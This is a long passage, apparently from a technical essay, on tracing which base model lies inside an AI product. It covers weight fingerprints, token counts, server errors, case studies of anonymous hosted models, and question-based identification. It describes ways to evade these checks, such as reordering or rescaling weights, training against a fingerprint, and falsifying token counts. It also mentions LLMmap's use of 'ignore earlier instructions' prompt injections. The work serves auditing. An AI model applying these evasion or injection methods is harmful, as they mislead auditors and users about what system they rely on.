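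One solution is to compare combinations of weights that reordering and rescaling don't change. In the small example, multiplying each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. The reordered and rescaled versions also give 11. HuRef (2024), one of the two methods Sionic AI recommends, uses products of whole weight matrices in a similar way. When Tang and colleagues tested it, every reordered model scored 1.000 against the original.

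However, these products change a lot during long training. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, scored only 0.018 against Llama 2, compared with 0.533 for the plain cosine. HuRef is therefore better at recognising a quickly disguised copy than a model that has been trained much further.

### Testing for a shared random start

A model trained from scratch starts from its own random weights, and its fine-tunes inherit that starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether two models started from independent random weights. By this definition, a student model that learned only from a teacher's answers is independent of the teacher.

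The test uses reordering to create its own baseline. Before training, the hidden units in a block are interchangeable, because their weights are random draws from the same distribution. Common training algorithms also treat every unit alike. A trained model with its units shuffled is therefore exactly as likely a result of training as the original. To compare models A and B, the investigator:

1. measures the similarity of A and B;
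2. shuffles A's hidden units at random and measures the similarity to B again, repeating this 99 times;
3. finds where the original score ranks among all 100.

If B is independent of A, the original order is no more likely to match B well than a shuffled one. It is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so its chance of coming first is 1 in 100. This chance is the p-value, and a small p-value is evidence against independence. The result holds whatever data the two models learned from and however B's developers trained it.

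Putting Solar Open's normalisation weights in random order barely changes their cosine similarity to GLM's. This check would have immediately shown that the similarity was weak evidence for the accusation that Solar Open was derived from GLM.

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 0.01. Zhu and colleagues therefore also devised a faster version that can give much smaller values. It pairs each hidden unit in A with one in B so that the total cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. It then checks whether the paired units have the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

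r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference in position for pair i. If a block has four units and the best pairing matches 1 with 1, 2 with 2, 3 with 4 and 4 with 3, then r is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Four units could line up like this by luck, but thousands couldn't. A standard formula turns r into a p-value for each layer, and Fisher's method combines the layers by adding up the logarithms of their p-values.

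The team tested 21 models with the same architecture as Llama-7B, which make 210 pairs. The 69 related pairs all had p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that a computer normally stores at full precision. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model that had since been trained on at least another 700 billion tokens. The p-values for the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for independent models.

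The test can answer questions that a vague model description leaves open. The description of vicuna-7b-v1.1, for example, doesn't specify which Llama model it was based on. Its p-value against Llama 2 was 0.16, which shows no sign of a connection, while the p-value for vicuna-7b-v1.5 was below the limit. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, shares its origin with Llama 2 70B.

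Such small p-values are useful when searching a large database. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, comparing a model with 2.9 million unrelated ones would produce about 0.0003 false matches on average, compared with hundreds of thousands for LLM DNA. This estimate applies only to models with the same architecture, because the test can't compare others.

A vendor can also defeat this version of the test by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. The p-value then looks like that of an independent model, so a high p-value doesn't prove that the vendor's model is independent.

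### A version that survives reordering

In Llama and many similar models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up". The model multiplies their results, so anyone who reorders the units has to move both sets the same way. Zhu and colleagues use this constraint in a second test.

To test whether two models share an origin, an investigator can feed the same text through both and record the gate and up values of every unit. The investigator then pairs the units of the two models twice, first using only the gate values and then using only the up values. If unit 7 in one model pairs with unit 912 in the other both times, and thousands of other units also keep the same partner, the models almost certainly share an origin, whatever order the units are in. In independent models, the two pairings are unrelated.

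The test doesn't require units to be in the same positions or blocks to be the same width, but this means its results are no longer exact p-values. In practice they behaved like p-values, spreading evenly across the 141 independent pairs and falling below the numerical limit of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for all 69 related pairs.

The researchers tried to provoke a false match by training two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. At four points during training, the test gave values from 0.027 to 0.809, so training on the same data didn't make the models look related.

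They also tried to hide a real match. In vicuna-7b-v1.5, they replaced one of the 32 feed-forward blocks at a time with a randomly initialized block, which they trained to imitate the original block's output. Comparing each new block with the matching block in Llama 2 still gave values below 10⁻²⁶ in every case, even though none of the new block's weights came directly from Llama 2.

Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning whole layers and hidden units from Llama 3.1 8B. The test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers each of the smaller model's 28 layers came from. The test also works on models without gate and up weights, such as GPT-2, but the investigator first has to replace their feed-forward block with one that has both sets of weights and has been trained to imitate the original.

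Zhu and colleagues didn't test quantized models. Neither version of the test shows whether two related models are a base and its fine-tune or two fine-tunes of the same base, so choosing among related models requires other evidence.

### Spectral fingerprints

Comparing two short lists of numbers takes much less work than matching thousands of hidden units for every pair of models. Chen and colleagues use the list of 224 numbers per model described earlier to distinguish pairs of unrelated models, pairs from the same series but of different sizes, and pairs with a shared base.

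Each number is the overall size of one weight matrix. It can also be calculated from the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The method is named after the set of singular values, which is called the spectrum.

For each of the seven kinds of matrix, the researchers line up the sizes from the first layer to the last and calculate the correlation between the two models. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its list by interpolation. The average of the seven correlations is a score that they call Trace:

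| Relationship | Pairs of models | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 27 | average 0.311 |
| Same series, different size | 10 | average 0.650, highest 0.930 |
| Shared base | 20 | lowest 0.997 |

The gap between shared-base pairs and the rest is clear, and it matters most for tracing a flaw. Same-series models are much harder to distinguish from unrelated ones. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.622, higher than six of the ten same-series pairs. The reported AUC for separating same-series from unrelated pairs is 0.850, meaning that a random same-series pair outscores a random unrelated pair 85% of the time. Two older methods had AUCs of 0.655 and 0.256, where guessing would give 0.5.

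Trace stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 after quantization to 8 or 4 bits, after removal of up to 30% of the individual weights, and after two fine-tunes were merged. It was also in that range in the "distillation" test, but the model tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, started with the weights of a Qwen model and was then trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The high score therefore identifies the Qwen base, and the test gives no evidence that Trace could identify the teacher.

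Adding a little random noise to the weights caused more trouble. Shared-base scores hardly changed, but three of the ten same-series scores fell sharply. The score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.617 to 0.029, which would make the two models look unrelated. The amount of noise is unclear because the paper gives 0.0001 as the standard deviation in one place and as the variance in another. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.01, which is 100 times larger.

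Chen and colleagues didn't test reordering, but it can't affect Trace, because a sum of squares is the same in any order. Rescaling probably can affect it. A vendor could double all the up weights in one layer and halve the outgoing weights to compensate, then use a different factor in the next layer. The model would produce the same outputs, but the magnitudes of its matrices would no longer rise and fall with the original's from layer to layer.

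Trace is so close to 1 for every shared-base pair that it can't show how much a fine-tune differs from its base. To measure that difference, the researchers take the 256 directions in which each matrix produces its strongest output and calculate how far these have rotated between the two models. The final score, subspace alignment, averages only the worst-aligned directions and layers, and equals 1 if none of the directions have rotated.

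Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 after fine-tuning on 5,200 examples and 0.889 after fine-tuning on 52,000. Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 0.814. The Instruct version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.208, presumably after far more training. However, 4-bit quantization alone reduced the score to 0.357, so an investigator can't interpret a low score without knowing whether the vendor quantized the model.

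### Computational trajectories

REEF, the second method that Sionic AI recommends, runs both models on the same 200 prompts and compares their hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It measures their similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't depend on the order of the channels.

Tang and colleagues found that REEF has the same weakness as the original Solar Open accusation. CKA scored two sets of random numbers at 0.976, because 200 samples are too few for hidden states with 8,192 channels. A corrected formula reduced this to 0.001, but seven unrelated language models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. With random weights in the same architectures, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so much of the similarity comes from training. Models trained on similar text seem to represent it in similar ways.

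REEF treats a score of 0.5 or more as a match, and by that standard it wrongly matched all 672 unrelated pairs in the team's main test. If Sionic AI had followed its own recommendation and run REEF on Solar Open and GLM, a high score would have been very weak evidence that the two models were related.

Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how the hidden state changes from layer to layer. They call this sequence of changes the model's computational trajectory. If h₀ is the hidden state before the first layer and hₗ is the state after l layers, TrFP calculates three numbers for each prompt and layer:

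- the relative size of the layer's change, ρₗ = ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖
- the difference from the previous layer, ρₗ − ρₗ₋₁
- the total distance from the start, ‖hₗ₊₁ − h₀‖

If the hidden state has length 10 and the next layer moves it by 2, then ρ is 0.2. If the layer after that has a ρ of 0.15, the difference is −0.05. All three numbers depend only on lengths, which stay the same when someone reorders the channels.

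At each layer, TrFP subtracts the average over all 200 prompts. This removes patterns that many models may share, such as large changes in particular layers, just as subtracting the mean corrected the Solar Open comparison. TrFP then calculates the cosine between the two models' numbers for each prompt and layer, and averages the results. If the models have different numbers of layers, it compares layers at about the same relative depth.

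The main test covered seven families of eight models each, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. With the threshold at 0.5, TrFP classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average, and unrelated pairs scored 0.248.

On descendants of Llama-2-7B, and on a reordered Llama-3.1-8B, it did much better than the two methods that compare weights directly:

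| Change to the model | Plain cosine | HuRef | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 13 billion tokens (Chinese-Llama-2) | 0.928 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| Training on 500 billion tokens (CodeLlama) | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.999 |
| Pruning to 1.3 billion weights | 0.023 | 0.450 | 0.884 |
| Reordering everything | 0.043 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Among real relatives, a merged model had the lowest TrFP scores, about 0.80 against each of the three models it combined. Quantized models scored between 0.83 and 0.92.

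The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows exactly how TrFP works and trains a model to avoid it. On the attacker's own prompts, the similarity to the original fell almost to −1, the lowest possible value. On the 200 prompts the researchers had kept secret, it stayed above 0.5, and stronger attacks mostly damaged the model. Anyone running a reference database would therefore have to keep their prompts private, which would make it harder for outsiders to check their results.

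A TrFP fingerprint for Llama-2-7B has 32 layers × 200 prompts × 3 numbers, which take up about 75 kilobytes, compared with 384 megabytes for HuRef. But TrFP requires running the model and recording its hidden states, so the investigator needs suitable hardware and software as well as the file.

The perfect score is also limited evidence of how the method would perform in a large search. A method that makes no errors in 672 trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.4%, and these trials reused the same seven families many times. At 0.4%, a search through 2.9 million models would return more than 11,000 false matches.

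### Which changes each method has faced

The three papers tested different changes, so it is hard to name a best method. "By design" in the table means that the mathematics implies the result but the researchers didn't test it.

| Change | Zhu and colleagues' second test | Trace | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Found every related pair | 0.997 or higher | 0.999 or higher |
| Quantization | Not tested | 1.000 | 0.83–0.92 |
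| Removing single weights | Not tested | 1.000 | Not tested |
| Removing whole layers or units | Found the matching layers | Not tested | 0.88 or higher |
| Merging by combining weights | Not tested | 1.000 | about 0.80 |
| Reordering | Unaffected by design | Unaffected by design | 0.997 |
| Rescaling hidden units | Unaffected by design | Probably fails | Unaffected by design |

An investigator could use Trace to shortlist candidates and the second independence test to check the best ones, much as BinaryAI shortlists functions and then checks them. Trace takes little enough computation to compare an unknown model with a whole database. If the vendor has quantized the model, the investigator first has to convert its weights back to ordinary numbers, and it would be sensible to try the test on a known quantized model before relying on it.

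Comparing the weights should usually be enough to find the base model's family if an ordinary vendor has fine-tuned the model and perhaps quantized it. A vendor who wants to hide the base could train it heavily, prune it, rescale and reorder the units, and then quantize the result. None of the three papers tested a model altered in all of these ways.

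## Identifying a hosted model from its tokenizer and server responses

When a vendor keeps the model on a server, an outsider can't compare its weights with those of known models. But along with the model's answer, most responses include the number of tokens in the request, because providers charge by the token. If the server can't process a request, it returns an error message whose wording depends on the operator's software. Hosting services also often publish the maximum length of text a model accepts and the settings it supports.

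AI companies sometimes try out a new model under a codename on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one interface. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) counts 20 such releases in 2025 and 2026. Developers can use the releases to test these clues, because the company often reveals the model's real name later.

### Counting tokens

A tokenizer normally splits the same text the same way every time, but two tokenizers may split it differently. For example, one may split a long number into single digits and another into groups of three. An investigator can send strings that reveal these differences and read the token counts in the responses.

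Each count also includes a chat wrapper, the markers and hidden instructions that the server adds to the user's text. If the wrapper stays the same, it adds a constant c:

count(u) = c + T(u)

where u is the string and T(u) is the number of tokens in it. To find c, the investigator can send a word like "Hello" that every candidate tokenizer treats as one token. If the server reports 41 tokens, c is 40. The investigator then subtracts 40 from the other counts and compares the results with those of known tokenizers, which anyone can download for most open models.

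Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| String | Count returned | Minus 40 | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B | Tokenizer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve digits | 44 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| A line of Python code | 54 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| A Russian sentence | 49 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Only tokenizer B matches on all three strings. Without the Russian sentence, C would have looked just as good.

An investigator who can send the same strings to a known hosted model doesn't need a tokenizer file. If the two models share a tokenizer, T(u) cancels out and their token counts differ by the same amount, c₁ − c₂, for every string.

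Token counts can show how an unpublished tokenizer splits text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test that added digits one at a time to the words "I ate" and sent each version to Claude's token-counting service. The count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on up to the fortieth, so the tokenizer seems to group digits in threes, whereas Qwen2.5 uses one token per digit. However, the counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 differed only when a string ended in a space.

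### What a match can and can't identify

A model's weights depend on how its tokenizer numbers tokens, so developers often keep one tokenizer for several generations of models, and fine-tuners usually keep the original model's tokenizer. If Anysphere had hidden Composer 2's label but kept the Kimi tokenizer, token counts could still have pointed to Kimi, but they couldn't have shown which version it was or how much Anysphere had changed the weights.

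Developers also reuse existing tokenizers for models they train themselves. The *LUNA-100M Program* page on Hugging Face states that the small LUNA models use the tokenizer of Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. A token count can't distinguish a LUNA model from a descendant of Pythia.

Models from the same family can also have different token counts. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, sent 30 texts to pairs of hosted models and scored each pair by the share of texts whose token counts differed by the most common amount. On the first 12 pairs, a threshold of 0.725 separated all the same-family pairs from the rest. Chen then applied that threshold to 12 new pairs. Only six returned enough data, and the test missed two of the four same-family pairs among them. Qwen3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B scored 0.54, and two DeepSeek V4 models scored 0.43. The models in each pair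 may differ in tokenizer, wrapper or counting method, but the counts don't show which.

Six pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the two misses show that a mismatch doesn't rule out a common family. Missing data are also a practical problem, since some Gemini responses had no token count and request limits blocked other comparisons. A customer who sees only the finished application will usually have no counts to compare.

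Operators can also falsify the token counts. Xi simulated this with a server that was presented as running GLM-5.3 but passed requests to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The server reported the number of tokens GLM-5.3 would have used, so the counts matched. Xi detected the substitution only by asking the model what it was, and it answered that it was Kimi. This check wouldn't work on a model instructed to hide its maker.

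Accurately reported token counts can help a buyer notice an unannounced change of model. In another of Xi's simulations, the server switched from GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o mini but kept the same model name. Before the switch, its counts matched those of a reference copy of GLM-5.3 on all five texts. Afterward, the differences ranged from −7 to 23 tokens. The counts would not reveal a switch between two models with the same tokenizer and wrapper.

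### Error messages and image tokens

An investigator can cause an error on purpose, for instance by sending an invalid parameter. Zhipu's servers return their own numbered code for this error, 1210. If an anonymous service returns the same code and wording, it probably runs on the same server software.

An application that returns the same error messages as a known model may still use a different model, since one company's servers can host many. And if another company hosts the same open-weight model, its servers will probably return different errors. So an error message is better evidence of who runs the server than of which model is on it. Knowing who runs the server is still useful if the vulnerability is in the server software.

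Models that accept images also turn them into tokens. If a model uses one token for each square of 28 × 28 pixels, an image of 1,120 × 840 pixels takes 40 × 30 = 1,200 tokens. An investigator can send images of several sizes to work out the size of the squares and the size above which the software shrinks images. Token counts for video also depend on how many frames the software samples per second.

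These rules vary a lot between developers, so a match is informative. But the counts depend on the code that prepares images and videos, and a developer can use that code with more than one model.

### Pony Alpha

Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026. Dave Dean, in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, suspected that it was Zhipu's GLM-5, which people expected that month. Dean sent it 17 strings, subtracted the wrapper with a baseline prompt, and compared the counts with four tokenizers on a local computer:

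| Tokenizer | Strings that matched |
|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 16 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5 | 11 of 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 of 17 |
| Llama 3 | 10 of 17 |

The three other tokenizers served as the control, showing how many matches an unrelated tokenizer can get. That number is high because six of the strings, including "Hello, world!", gave the same token count with all four tokenizers. On the 11 strings that could distinguish them, GLM-4 matched 10 and the others matched four or five each.

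The token counts for two strings matched only GLM-4. One was a 15-digit number that took 9 tokens, compared with 15 for Qwen2.5 and 5 for the other two. The other was a pair of control markers that GLM models use. Such markers make especially good test strings because a tokenizer that has them in its vocabulary counts each as one token, while others break them into ordinary pieces of text.

The only mismatch was a row of three emoji, which took 7 tokens on Pony Alpha and 9 on GLM-4. Dean suggested that Zhipu had slightly updated the tokenizer and saw this as a sign of a new model. That is possible, but Dean would presumably also have accepted a perfect match as evidence for GLM-5, so the mismatch adds little evidence.

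Dean concluded that the tokenizer was very similar to GLM-4's and that the model was probably GLM-5. Five days after the model appeared, Zhipu confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system, according to Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026). Dean had identified the developer from the tokenizer but guessed the version from Zhipu's expected release, acknowledging that two GLM versions would probably share a tokenizer.

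### Hunter Alpha

The next case shows what can happen when people rely on weaker clues. Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, and many developers thought it was DeepSeek's unreleased V4. Reuters reported these reasons:

- Its profile listed a trillion parameters and a context window (the longest text it can handle) of up to a million tokens, as rumours had predicted for V4.
- It said its training data ended in May 2025, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave.
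- Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, considered its style of reasoning probably the strongest sign, because such a style is "hard to disguise".

None of these observations included a control showing how often other developers' models would also fit. Xi later found that 48 of the 422 models on OpenRouter in August had a context window of exactly 1,048,576 tokens, the same as Hunter Alpha. A window of that size was never specific to DeepSeek, though it may have been rarer in March.

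Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, compared Hunter Alpha with DeepSeek's existing models. He found differences in "token-related behaviour" and architecture, and concluded that Hunter Alpha was probably not V4. Reuters doesn't give his measurements, so it is hard to judge how strong his evidence was.

He was right. On 18 March, Xiaomi's AI team said Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. OpenRouter now says the same on its *Hunter Alpha* page. The team's leader, Luo Fuli, used to work at DeepSeek. That might explain some of the resemblance, but I know of no evidence that it does.

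In August, after the correction, the newsletter item *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* repeated the mistake. It described Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek V4 and listed this as a reason to suspect that DeepSeek had made the next anonymous model.

### Ox Alpha

That model, Ox Alpha, appeared on 20 August 2026 and accepted text, images and video. Two days later, King of Computer Media's *Anonymous model “牛來” Ox Alpha appears on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that a researcher called dax had sent 25 prompts to both Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3. Ox Alpha's token count was exactly 75 higher for every prompt, presumably because of a longer wrapper. The article said people widely believed Ox Alpha was a version of GLM-5.3 that could also handle images and video.

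Xi repeated the comparison on 23 August with more controls. On three short prompts, an unrelated model, Step 3.7 Flash, also differed from Ox Alpha by exactly 75 tokens. Two other unrelated models, Hy3 and Kimi K3, also differed from Ox Alpha by a constant or nearly constant number of tokens. Someone who used only those prompts would have found five matches, three of them false.

Adding longer texts in Chinese and English solved the problem. Over a set of 20 prompts, the difference from Step 3.7 Flash ranged from 69 to 77, and the differences from the other two unrelated models also varied. The difference from GLM-5.3 remained 75, but so did the difference from the older GLM-5.2.

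To choose between those two, Xi looked at the models' published settings. Of the 422 models on OpenRouter, only six had the same context window and maximum output as Ox Alpha. Three of these also had the same reasoning settings: Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and an entry called "glm-latest". Xi also reports that only one model remained after matching the accepted input types as well. That model was presumably Ox Alpha itself, since GLM-5.3 accepted only text, so this last step did not help identify it.

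According to the same newsletter item, a reported match with cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer, had led some people to suspect Microsoft instead of Zhipu. The item doesn't say how many strings matched or which other tokenizers anyone had tried. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 use similar rules to cl100k_base for the first step of splitting text, so unrelated models are likely to match on some strings.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, identified Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August and released the weights (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026). The next day, Xi sent four of the original prompts to the named model through both OpenRouter and Zhipu's own service. The token counts were exactly 75 lower than Ox Alpha's. This positive control showed that the test could identify the right model once its name was public.

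Xi didn't publish a dated prediction before the announcement, and the evidence that Xi made one comes from files Xi kept. The 22 August article is better evidence that people had identified the model family in advance. Xi also didn't predict the "Flash" variant.

### Combining the clues

The identification of Ox Alpha relied on video token counts and server error messages as well as the text tokenizer. Tabbit's *Jonathan Turner* (2026) summarises a post from 25 August that collected other people's measurements. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on 50 of 50 strings, but matched Gemini, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiMo on 9 to 18. On four video clips, its token counts were the same as those of GLM-5V-Turbo, an earlier Zhipu model that accepts images and video. Its server returned error messages identical to GLM-5.3's, including code 1210. Neither Turner nor Tabbit repeated the tests, so these figures are less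 certain than Xi's.

The clues had several different causes:

| Clue | Likely cause | Who else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Text token counts | Tokenizer and wrapper | A developer that reused GLM's tokenizer |
| Video token counts | Code that prepares video | A developer that reused Zhipu's code |
| Error messages | Server software | Any developer whose model Zhipu hosts |
| Context window and other settings | Operator's choices | An operator that chose the same settings |
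| Refusal of audio | The model or the operator's choices | Developers of the many models without audio |

Any other explanation has to account for all of the evidence, including the token counts and the error messages. If another company had trained a model with GLM's tokenizer and run it on its own servers, the token counts would match but the error messages wouldn't. Zhipu could also have hosted another company's model, which would explain the error messages, but that model probably wouldn't use GLM's tokenizer.

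Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 9 that Zhipu made the model, and that 2% of other developers' models use GLM's tokenizer. If a Zhipu model is certain to match, a match is 1 / 0.02 = 50 times as likely for a Zhipu model as for another developer's. A match therefore raises the odds to 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%.

Testing another 500 strings would hardly change this. More strings help to rule out accidental matches, as Xi's longer texts did, but a model whose developer had reused the tokenizer would match on all 500. The tests by dax, Xi and others therefore count as one clue about the developer. Someone who treated four such tests as independent would multiply the odds by 50⁴, or 6.25 million, and become almost certain without justification.

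Now suppose that Zhipu's servers host 10% of other developers' models. An error message that matches Zhipu's is then 10 times as likely for a Zhipu model as for another developer's, which raises the odds that the model is Zhipu's to 500 to 9, a probability of about 98%. This assumes that other developers who use GLM's tokenizer are no more likely than the rest to rent Zhipu's servers. They probably are more likely, since a company that fine-tunes a GLM model might well pay Zhipu to host it, so the true probability would be between 85% and 98%.

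The three video matches are closer to one clue, because anyone who reused Zhipu's video code would reproduce the sampling of frames, the scaling with a clip's length and the scaling with its resolution all at once. King of Computer Media treats them as independent. The refusal of audio is even weaker evidence, because an operator can switch audio off. The article used it to rule out Xiaomi's MiMo, which accepts audio.

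Even the correct answer left out that Ox Alpha wasn't simply GLM-5.3 with further training, though it had the same tokenizer and nearly the same name. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes a model with 320 billion parameters and a different attention mechanism from that of GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and the same base as GLM-5.3. If someone had found a flaw in GLM-5.3's weights that August, the matching token counts would have been a good reason to test Ox Alpha for it, but not to assume that it was there.

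## Identifying a model from its answers

Token counts and error messages come from the software around a model, so they reveal its developer more readily than its version. The answers depend on the weights, and they are often all that the customer of a finished application can see. An investigator can use them to answer three different questions:

- Which model on a list of known models is this?
- Does this model descend from a particular base model?
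- Is the service still running the model it ran before, or the one it advertises?

These questions need different methods. A tool that picks a name from a list should be able to distinguish Heron-7B from its fine-tune triage-chat, while a test of descent should show that the two are related. A test for changes should detect a switch from one to the other but doesn't have to identify either.

### Choosing questions that separate models

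*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents a tool that asks an application eight questions, then picks the model inside it from a list. The tool is named after Nmap, a program that identifies a computer's operating system by sending it unusual network messages and studying the replies.

The difficulty is that the same model answers differently in different applications. The vendor adds a system prompt (hidden instructions such as "You are a fitness assistant") and chooses a temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The application may also insert retrieved documents or tell the model to reason step by step. A useful question therefore needs two properties, which the team defines with a measure d of how different two answers are:

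between models = average of d(answer of model v, answer of model v′)

within a model = average of d(answer of v in setup s, answer of v in setup s′)

The first average should be high and the second low. "Write a poem" would probably fail because one model writes a different poem each time. "What is 2 + 2?" would fail because every model gives the same answer.

Questions about the model itself work well, even though the answers are often false. A false answer can still identify a model if that model gives it consistently and others don't. Only one of the models tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct named DeepMind. Developers often train on the outputs of other companies' models, which probably explains many of these errors.

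Harmful requests, such as asking how to build a bomb, also help identify a model because most models refuse them whatever the system prompt, and each tends to word its refusal in its own way. The eight questions also include a true-or-false question about climate change and a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish. Three of the eight begin with a prompt injection, text that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Adding an injection to a question about who created the model raised accuracy by 4%.

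The team chose the eight questions from a pool of about 50. They trained a classifier on each question alone and kept the best one. They then tried adding each remaining question, kept the best combination, and repeated this until they had eight. This takes about 370 rounds of training, whereas trying every set of eight would take more than 500 million. The method also favours questions that complement one another. Some were weak on their own but helped to separate a few models that were hard to tell apart with the others.

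### From eight answers to a signature

LLMmap converts each question and each answer into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A small neural network shortens each pair of embeddings to 384 numbers and then combines the eight pairs into one list of 384, which is the application's signature. In closed-set mode, where the application's model is always one of the known models, a final layer turns the signature into a score for each of them.

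To train and test the network, the researchers simulated applications on their own computers, combining 42 models with 60 system prompts, various sampling settings, and templates for retrieval and step-by-step reasoning. They trained it on 75 setups per model. None of the system prompts, settings or templates in the test had appeared in training.

LLMmap identified the right version about 90% of the time after three questions and 95.3% after eight, compared with 2.4% for a random guess. Accuracy was 90% or higher for 41 of the 42 models. The exception was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%. LLMmap mostly confused it with fine-tuned versions of it, such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B. That mistake would matter little to someone looking for a flaw in Llama 3, since Smaug might well have inherited it.

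The 95% result comes from a test on models from 2024 or earlier, including six closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model was equally common in the test, and about 80% of the simulated applications used neither retrieval nor step-by-step reasoning. Most importantly, the correct model was always among the candidates.

Vendors can also make identification harder. When the researchers simulated an application that replaced any answer containing a refusal or a model's name, accuracy fell by more than half, but switching to other kinds of question largely restored it. Even 30 ordinary requests from a public collection, such as "Recommend a movie for me", gave about 90% accuracy, and a vendor can't block such requests without blocking its customers.

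### Models that aren't on the list

LLMmap also has an open-set mode, which lets people add models without retraining the network. The network trains on pairs of answer sets and learns to give similar signatures to two sets from the same model, even when the system prompts differ, and dissimilar signatures to sets from different models. To add a model, someone asks it the eight questions in several setups, averages the signatures and stores the result. LLMmap identifies the model inside an application by finding the stored signature with the highest cosine similarity to the application's.

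This mode was right 91% of the time for models that the network had seen in training. When the researchers left each model out of training in turn and added only its signature, the average fell to 81%. Accuracy was 82% on ten other models, including five from families that the network had never seen. The last two figures are more relevant to a growing database, because nobody will retrain the network for every new release.

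A nearest match always exists, even if the application's model isn't in the database. Pasquini and colleagues found that typical distances varied too much from model to model for a single maximum distance to work as a cut-off for rejecting matches. They instead trained a second classifier to decide whether a model was in the database, using six statistics of its distances to all the stored signatures, including the minimum, mean and variance. The classifier was right 82% of the time in a test where half of the cases involved models in the database.

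### Learning from ordinary answers

Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, considered an investigator who can't choose the questions, for example because a model works inside a product and only its output is visible. They collected answers from 14 models to 5,000 requests that people had sent to chatbots, and trained a classifier to recognise which model had written each one. They then compared it with a retrained LLMmap on 1,000 simulated applications:

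| Method | Accuracy at n = 1 | Accuracy at n = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 71.8% | 74.8% |
| Classifier of ordinary answers | 70.8% | 79.5% |
| Both together | 80.5% | 85.7% |
| Asking for the model's name | 31.6% | Not reported |

Here n is the number of answers a method used. The combined method takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the two classifiers give each model. It presumably used twice as many answers as either method alone, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

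To get the 31.6%, the study used one language model to write prompts designed to reveal the name and a second to score each reply from 1 to 3 and suggest improvements. This repeated until a reply scored 3 or the attempts ran out. Another call to a language model then extracted the name from the reply. Simply asking "What model are you?" once might do worse. The figure is also uncertain, because the study's results for individual model families imply only about 23%. Both figures are far below those for the other methods.

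LLMmap's fall from 95% to 75% is harder to explain, since choosing among 14 models should be easier than choosing among 42. Bhardwaj and Mishra had to write their own system prompts because LLMmap's developers hadn't published the full set. They describe training LLMmap at temperatures below 0.5 and testing it above 0.5, so the test answers were more random than any it had learned from. The list also included three large Llama models, two Mixtral models and three GPT models, and models from the same family are easy to confuse.

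The results by family suggest that many of the errors came from confusing models in the same family. Added up over the 1,000 applications, they imply that LLMmap named the right family 89% of the time, the classifier of ordinary answers 94%, and the two together 98%. Tools for compiled code also have difficulty telling versions apart.

The comparison also favours the classifier because it learned from about 70,000 answers, while LLMmap learned from only 8,400 (eight questions put to 75 applications per model). In LLMmap's original test, accuracy rose steeply over the first few questions, but here it hardly rose after the first, so the retrained version may not have learned to use the later questions well. The test therefore shows that ordinary answers contain enough information to identify a model, but it is weak evidence that they work better than chosen questions.

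### AdaptPrint

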